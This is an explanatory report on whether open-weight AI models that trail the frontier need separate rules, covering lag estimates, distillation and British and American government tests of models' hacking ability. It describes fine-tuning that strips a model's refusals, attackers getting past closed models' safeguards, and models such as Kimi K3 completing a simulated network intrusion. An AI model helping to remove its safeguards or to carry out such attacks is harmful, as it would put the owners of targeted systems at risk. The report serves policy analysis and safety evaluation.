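# Open-weight AI models that trail the frontier and whether they need different rules

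## What open-weight models are and what the question asks

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't take them back. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through servers run by its developer or a partner. The best open-weight models are usually some months behind the frontier, which is the highest ability of any publicly available model.

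Governments are now deciding whether open-weight models that trail the frontier need their own rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to treat these models differently: special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or special exemptions, such as relief from reporting duties. A regulator could also apply the same rules to all models of a given ability, whether or not their weights are open.

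### What a user can do with the weights

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers that determine the result. Training on a vast number of examples sets their values. Anyone who has the trained weights and a comparatively short program to run them has the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, would fit on a portable hard drive. It has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* (2026).

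Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and much of that is spent on training compute. Several laws set thresholds based on training compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Someone who downloads the finished file pays none of the development cost, but may still need substantial resources to use it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve or modify. They therefore expect misuse of open-weight models at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

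People who use a closed model send requests and receive answers through a service the developer controls. As safeguards, the developer can train the model to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse, and ban accounts. Someone who has a model's weights can run it on a private machine where the developer sees nothing, keep it permanently, and pass it on.

They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach the model a neglected language or make it stop refusing requests. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted in its 2024 report on models with widely available weights that such changes take far less skill and computing power than training from scratch. The result is a derivative model,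 which its maker can publish in turn.

The line between open and closed models is a little blurred. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a gradient from models nobody outside the company can use, through those available via chat websites and programming interfaces, to those released with weights, code and data. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, but the company keeps the weights and can end the arrangement at any time.

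### Why "open source" is usually the wrong name

Most of these models are not open source, although people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has also published one for AI. It requires developers to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and to provide the complete training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

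Few developers of leading models go that far. Meta released its Llama models without the training code, and its Llama 2 licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from high-revenue businesses that resell access to the model.

The missing parts matter to researchers because an outsider with only the weights can test how a model behaves but cannot check whether a benchmark's questions were in its training data. Those missing parts matter much less to someone who wants to misuse the model, because the weights are enough to run and change it.

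### What openness is good for

In July 2026, technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The signatories first argued that businesses can save money by running a small, cheap model for routine work and paying frontier prices only for problems that need them. They added that open models let businesses avoid depending on one supplier, let hospitals and banks keep sensitive records on their own machines, and let companies that could never afford to train a model compete with those that did. ComplexDiscovery observes that many of the signatories have money at stake; Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which people run these models. Still, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed about access, competition and customer control, although he did not sign the letter and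 his company sells a closed model. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Researchers use open-weight models because some work on how models function internally is impossible without the weights. A downloaded model also stays the same, while closed developers regularly retire versions that published results depend on.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) accepts most of these benefits, with qualifications. Open developers generally lack the logs of user conversations that closed developers use to improve their products. Open weights also do little to reduce concentration further up the supply chain, where a few firms make the chips.

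### Riskier than what?

Whether an open-weight model needs stricter rules depends on what one compares it with, and people in this debate often switch comparisons without noticing.

An open-weight model differs from a closed model of equal ability only in who controls it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that it banned and reported the accounts. If those people had been running a downloaded model, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and would probably never have known. That difference is real, but it would be larger if closed models were secure. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate. A determined user can remove an open-weight model's safeguards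 altogether.

A closed model at the frontier can also do more than an open-weight model that trails it, and new dangers will normally show up in the closed model first. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps keep the lag short. Amodei thinks distillation on an industrial scale can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

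The letter's signatories prefer to compare open-weight models to ordinary open-source software, which is a flattering comparison. Bommasani and colleagues cite a European Commission estimate that about €1 billion of investment in open-source software had an impact of €65 to €95 billion on the European economy, and they know of no empirical evidence that open software is less secure than closed software. They also warn that open models are "reminiscent of, but not the same as" such software, since developers build them from datasets as well as code.

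The analogy with software seems weakest on repair. Dries Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, describes how repair works at Drupal, the open-source website software he founded. Someone reports a flaw privately, a security team prepares a fix, and site owners learn of the flaw when they can install the fix. This works because the people running the software want it repaired. Someone who has removed a model's refusals does not want them back and will not install the update. Buytaert, who firmly supports open weights, draws a different lesson from software. He argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. The developer is responsible for testing and release, the company that builds a product for what it lets the model do, and the user for deliberate misuse.

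### The argument that a trailing model adds little

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If they can already do something harmful with a search engine, a closed model or a model they downloaded last year, a new release that lets them do it again adds little risk. Bommasani and colleagues made this idea central to their 2023 policy brief, and Kapoor and colleagues turned it into a procedure in February 2024. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attacker, works out how much of the harm happens without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models make the harm worse, estimates how easily new defences could handle the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

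Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for the job, there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded at it with open models, and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users were fine-tuning open image models on particular victims, after which people with no expertise could produce the pictures. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They made the judgment about software flaws in early 2024, on the condition that defenders kept better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence did not shift dramatically as models improved.

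The argument about a model that trails the frontier is that a more capable closed model is already on sale, so anyone the trailing model could help has already had help for months.

NTIA calls a risk from open-weight models marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, from other technologies and less capable models, and from weights already in circulation. A model that trails the frontier can look harmless by comparison and still pose more risk than the weights already in circulation. The best open-weight model, though behind the frontier, is more capable than anything people could download before its release.

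Small increases in risk can also add up over repeated releases. The previous edition of the safety review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can end in one that nobody would have accepted at the outset. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by about 2.6. NTIA adds that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another.

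The concept can still be useful. Buytaert builds it into a test for governments that want to block a release. They should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he thought there would eventually be one.

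### The argument that every level arrives in the end

The opposing view is that a model's danger depends on its absolute ability. A model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus is dangerous whether or not a better model exists.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates two things that policy can aim at. One is the frontier, which moves and which only a few rich developers can reach. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, and that gets cheaper every year after someone first attains it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the reason in a simple formula:

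p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance p. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so both functions rise over time. Each year a fixed budget buys more performance, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead, while any given level of performance costs less, which lets developers with smaller budgets reach it later. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

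As long as progress continues and somebody keeps publishing weights, open models will eventually reach every capability level that closed models have reached, but without the monitoring and account bans that applied to the closed models.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare after a capability appears in closed models and before it is available in open weights. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Whether it is long enough depends on the defence, as an invented example shows.

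Suppose that in month 0 a closed model becomes able to break into a common kind of office software and to help a novice make a dangerous virus. The lag is five months, so in month 5 an open-weight model can do both. Fixing the software and getting customers to install the fix takes three months, so that defence is ready two months before the open-weight model has the capability. Developing a vaccine and building the factories for it takes two years, so for nineteen months people can download a model that helps them make the virus while there is no vaccine against it.

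In general, the exposed period is s + d − L, or zero if that is negative, where s is the delay before work on the defence begins, d is how long the work takes, and L is the lag. Doubling the lag to ten months still leaves fourteen months without a vaccine. A slow start can create an exposed period even in the easy case. If testers notice the hacking ability only in month 3, the software fix comes in month 6, one month late.

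The two-year figure is invented, but it reflects a worry Amodei has raised. He fears that capable models could make it quick to turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, while defence would take years even in the best case.

Toner concludes that governments should use the time to prepare instead of trying to stop the spread for good, which she thinks would be invasive and futile. Her suggestions include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She would also lengthen the window by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and modestly delaying their wide release. She admits that if AI advances very fast, the window may be too short for any of these measures. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI (2024)* makes a similar case for measures that inhibit dangerous uses, block the initial harm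 or limit the damage afterwards.

The example's timeline is oversimplified. *Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)* distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute through any channel. A criminal who can trick the closed model into helping in month 0 does not need to wait until month 5. One who lacks the hardware to run a very large model may have to wait much longer.

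Both arguments therefore depend on how well the closed model's safeguards hold during the lag. If they hold, attackers have not really had the capability, so the open release gives them something new. If they fail, the open release adds little, but defenders did not get their five-month head start over attackers.

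## How far open models trail the frontier

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier range from about two months to ten, and a short lag leaves defenders little time to prepare. The estimates differ partly because analysts use different tests, measure the lag from different dates and treat near-ties differently. But part of the disagreement reflects real differences in performance, because open-weight models seem to do worse on questions their developers could not have seen in advance.

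### Subtracting one date from another

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated this lag for major releases since May 2024. He used scores from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time.

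Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on the index. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

After a leading open model is released, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December it still led the open models and was 93 days behind, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368. The average lag over all calendar days is therefore longer than the average over release days. If each open model arrives L days behind and then leads for T days, the average lag is L + T/2. With Kimi's 64 days and a hypothetical 120 days until the next record, that would be 124 days, nearly twice the lag at release.

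Raschka found that several flagship open releases were roughly two to six months behind the frontier at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that unsettled stock markets in early 2025, was 130. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. If American developers had been the only ones publishing weights, the lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93.

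All these figures show how long ago closed models first had the abilities of today's best open model, whereas a defender wants to know when open models will match today's closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, explains that nobody can answer this directly because a lag can be measured only after an open model catches up. For example, in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same score thresholds 4.3 months later. Until that happens again, any forecast of when open models will catch up with today's closed ones assumes that the next lag will resemble the last.

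### Epoch AI's general index

A model can do unusually well on any single test, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests in its Capabilities Index. It fits a statistical model to the scores to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is. This puts the AI models on one scale even when they have been given different tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months later, scores 158.

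Epoch's researchers then took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

The phrase "not significantly better" matters because the scores are uncertain. In spring 2026 the best open model in Epoch's table, Kimi K2.6, scored 152, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. To allow for this uncertainty, the researchers drew many random samples from the table of test results and refitted the index to each one. They counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous, and the lag rose from four months to six when they required the open model's best estimate to be higher.

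The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch doesn't give a confidence interval for the gap in months.

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, for the period since January 2023. The rise from three months to four doesn't by itself show that open models are falling further behind, because the two averages cover very different lengths of time and the choice of tie-breaking rule alone changes the newer average by two months.

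People also quote a figure of seven months from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by that much on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This is different from the gap between open models and the frontier. The two are easy to confuse because the best open models are now mostly Chinese, but until mid-2024 the best ones came from elsewhere, and Chinese open models were notably further behind.

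### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the gap differ most between public and private tests. Anyone can download the questions in a public test, so the questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score improves. The organisers of a private test keep the questions secret.

*How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models on 17 tests, eight of them private. For most tests, the researchers set a threshold at every 5% of the score and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. After they dropped thresholds where an important model had never been tested, about 110 measurements remained. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

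The length of the lag affects whether defenders are ready before attackers have an open model with a dangerous ability. Suppose a defence is ready six months after a closed model first shows the ability. If open models lag by four months, attackers have one for two months before the defence is ready. If the lag is eight to ten months, the defence is ready two to four months before the open model.

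The figure from private tests is probably closer to the truth about general ability, but several of those tests are only partly private. OpenAI had access to material from one of them, FrontierMath, which may have raised closed models' scores and so lengthened the apparent lag. Another test that the study counts as private comes from METR, a research nonprofit that scores models by how long a task would take a person. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's data and put the lag at only 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. Even so, a short lag on one private test is a reason not to treat 8 to 10 months as a constant.

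The way testers run open models can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often send them to an outside company that hosts the model and promises not to keep the data, instead of using the developer's own service. These companies sometimes set the model up badly, which lowers its scores in ways that are hard to detect. An attacker who runs the model properly would then get better results than the testers did.

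A gap measured in points can jump even when neither model has changed. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which is separate from the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis then replaced the set of tests. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, a gap of 18 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of the wider gap came from newer closed models and some from added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one on how often a model makes things up. On the Progress Index, the same two models were 31 points apart in early December. Raschka's figure of 93 days is easier to interpret than either gap in points.

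Whether the lag is growing or shrinking depends on the starting date. In yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on the Intelligence Index, the lag peaks at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then shrinks to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the LessWrong study, the lag is smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. DeepSeek released R1 between those two dates, and the lag fell by more than half in a month.

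SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which closed developers find an advance, open developers copy it, and the closed developers move on. This cycle makes it risky to forecast the lag by extending a straight line. Dborin's *Prediction* showed that the trend on the headline index would bring the lag to zero on 3 December 2026, although the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

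The choice of tests matters for single models too. Raschka's figure for Llama 3.1 405B is only 71 days, but on the tasks in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and first did so with that generation of Llama. Developers can also choose tests that suit their models. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came tenth on the Vals Index, an outside test of practical work.

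Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed models are more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. This difference probably matters less for some kinds of misuse than for office work, because someone looking for a flaw in a program can run an unreliable model a hundred times and needs it to succeed only once.

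Estimates of the gap usually leave out models that only their developers can use. Leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. Defenders could use those months to prepare, but only if the developer tells them what it has found.

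The lag also differs between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months for figuring out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs, and six to seven months for hacking. A regulator worried about one danger should use the lag for the relevant skill, if anyone has measured it.

### Why open models stay behind

Open models probably trail the frontier mainly because their developers have less compute. A developer with more chips can train larger models, serve more customers and run more experiments, which take up most of the compute at AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open models, combined. Anson Ho, who makes this comparison in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), finds little reason to expect a poorer company to make up the difference by inventing better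 methods faster, since richer companies can pay more for researchers and test more ideas.

Developers behind the frontier can still copy its advances, and it helps them a great deal to know that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's, sometimes with several times less compute.

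Copying also explains why the lag doesn't disappear. Ho points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, and by then the leaders would have made further progress. The leaders can copy too, and can do so easily when the follower publishes its weights and methods.

ChinaTalk compares the follower to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in the leader's slipstream. Specialised training data that a leading company buys at a high price may cost a tenth as much a few months later. Researchers also change jobs and take their ideas with them. A follower that caught up would lose much of this help, because it mostly depends on someone else being ahead.

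### What distillation can transfer

Distillation is the most disputed form of copying. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that the original technique, from 2015, was more exact. The new model learned to match the probabilities that the stronger model gave to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to a closed model don't reveal those probabilities, so a rival has to train on the text alone.

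Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and some sell tools that let customers do the same, as the think tank CNAS (2026) observes. The political argument is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, which Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of doing.

DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on answers from R1, and the results are some of the best public evidence of how much ability transfers this way. Epoch AI collected the scores below, which are for competition mathematics (AIME), an easier mathematics test (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Size is the number of weights the model uses at any one step.

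| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's score on MATH, the easier test, but lost well over half of it on harder mathematics. Looking only at MATH would make distillation seem almost perfect. Based on this and a few other cases, Ho guesses that distillation can improve a broad range of skills as much as several times more compute would, but not as much as ten times more.

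Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are enough to distil R1, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But more answers don't always help, and Lambert reports many cases in which a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse.

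He also says that distillation can't replace the large-scale reinforcement learning that the best models now go through, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. The model has to produce these attempts itself, which accounts for most of the cost. A company can use another model's answers to get started, but it still needs the chips and software for this stage.

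Closed developers try to limit copying by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning. This works well for mathematics problems, where the visible answer may be a single number, but poorly for programming. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer sees every action and can run the code to check whether it is worth learning from. In ChinaTalk's view, programming is the area where Chinese developers have gained most from following closed developers and are closest to the frontier. This is a security concern because a model that programs well has most of the skills needed to break into computers.

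Estimates of distillation's overall effect vary a lot. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them 13 months ahead. ChinaTalk reports that the institute estimates distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each adds 3.25 months, and distillation helps as much as having four times the compute. That agrees with Ho's "several times", but both estimates rely on the same DeepSeek experiments, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

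Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, disagrees. He accepts that training on a stronger model's answers is an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but thinks people have overstated the effect of distillation and that Chinese progress would not stop without it. Lambert also doubts that distillation is crucial, or that anyone could easily express its effect in months.

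Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months by the end of 2026. If it does, it will be hard to say why, because closed developers made distillation harder at about the same time as the United States tightened its rules on access to chips.

### Keeping the best model closed

The lag depends on business decisions as well as ability, since any company at the frontier could end it by publishing its weights. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and then kept its Muse Spark model closed. After DeepSeek-R1, Baidu opened a model it had meant to keep closed.

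A developer that sells access to its model would give away its product by releasing the weights, and most developers of open models pay for them with some other business. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which says that Nvidia hopes its open models will sell chips and that Alibaba uses its own to bring customers to its cloud service. Start-ups such as Moonshot have no other business to support their models. RedMonk also found that developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety checks. Whatever the reason, the delay also applies to attackers who need the weights.

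User feedback, which open developers mostly lack, may also become more important. Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects) that closed developers may be able to train their models directly on it.

### From the data centre to the desktop

Once the weights are public, it takes more time for the same ability to run on hardware that ordinary people own. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from at most a year earlier. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the study, the card was an RTX 5090, which costs about $2,500, and the delay was 6 to 12 months from the original frontier model. Consumer hardware catches up because developers distil the abilities of large models into small ones, and because chips and open models improve.

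Kimi K3 is far too large for a single consumer graphics card. Its 1.56 terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive, but running the model at a useful speed requires holding them in fast memory, and they would fill the memory of nearly fifty RTX 5090s. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips. Mozilla's report lists 64 or more chips for serving the model, and describes it as open but not runnable by most people who have a copy.

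Tom's Hardware points out that the short lag Mozilla found is for models running in data centres. In the same report, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. A model that fits on one chip may still be too large for a consumer graphics card. Inkling-Small, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single data-centre chip but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, more than five times what a consumer RTX 5090 has.

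A criminal group or a government can rent suitable machines and start work when the weights appear, so for them the lag is a few months. Someone with a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model or pay a hosting company to run the large one, and the company can see the requests and close the account.

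## Government tests of hacking ability in open models

Tests of general ability are a poor measure of how well a model can break into computers, so the British and American governments test that separately. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science and technology department, does this in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does it in the United States. In July 2026, both agencies published tests of the leading Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models were several months behind the best closed models at hacking, though one of them completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish.

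### Short tasks and a long attack

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. The first test had 70 short tasks, each covering one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

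At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, The Last Ones, used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The testers couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

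AISI's reported lag of 4 to 7 months reflects different results on two kinds of test, not a margin of error. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven behind on the long network attack. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few networks. The range also understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro was. On the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

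For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the change in his newsletter as a shrinking gap (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). The gap probably did shrink, but the evidence is weak because the two ranges overlap, the new one is based on two models, and the older one comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail.

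The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures somewhat overstate the saving, since a cheap run that stalls early achieves less. But the open models were still cheaper on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

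AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. It also warns against applying the result to other dangers, such as biological weapons.

CAISI reached a similar figure with a different method. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and combined the results of several hacking tests into one scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve ten out of eleven with 400 more points. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and its general ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a lag of six months.

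Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had ranked the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming. But on a private programming test that CAISI wrote, the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

### Kimi K3 and the closed leaders

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the strongest American models, which the institutes do not name. The figures below that are given to one decimal place come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

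| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model earns a little credit for causing a crash and the most for gaining full control, which means it can run any code it likes. Kimi K3 therefore scored 32.2% without ever gaining full control, while the American models gained it on about half of the flaws. Differences of a few points on this test mean little, because CAISI had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4% two weeks earlier.

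Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the American models, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason. If Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers, those answers would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. This explanation is plausible but hard to test from outside. It doesn't fit GLM-5.2 very well, because CAISI found that model closer to the frontier in hacking than in general capability.

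The institutes had switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the models' full abilities. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, and overstates how much more help a criminal could get from a closed model. Kimi K3 may be more useful than a closed model to someone who can't get past the closed model's safeguards, even though Kimi K3 scored lower.

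Kimi K3 also completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They stressed that the simulated network was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, has no defenders, and doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms.

### One success in ten

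A closed model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, when AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That version succeeded in three runs of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Digital Today reports two tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two runs in the first and three in the later one. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six runs (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By July the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven runs of ten.

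Kimi K3 was only about three months behind when measured by the date of first success, but that date depends partly on luck. A model that completes the attack one time in twenty has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs, so two equally good models could easily get different results.

Ten runs are also too few to measure reliability well. A model that succeeds 30% of the time in the long run would get one success or none in about 15% of such tests. Kimi K3 may therefore have been as reliable as Mythos Preview was in April, or much less so. It was almost certainly less reliable than the leaders in July, because a model with a 60% success rate would do that badly in fewer than one in 500 tests.

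How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can try again. If each run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds in 70% of runs has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in two runs, while a model that succeeds in 10% of runs needs 22 runs to reach 90%. Open models are so cheap that the extra runs may cost less than a few attempts with a closed model.

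A model can retry without consequence in the simulation, but failed attempts on a real network can alert its defenders. An attacker targeting one well-guarded company therefore needs a reliable model. A criminal who will take any victim can use an unreliable one, because a method that fails nine times in ten still works on many networks if there are enough weak ones to try.

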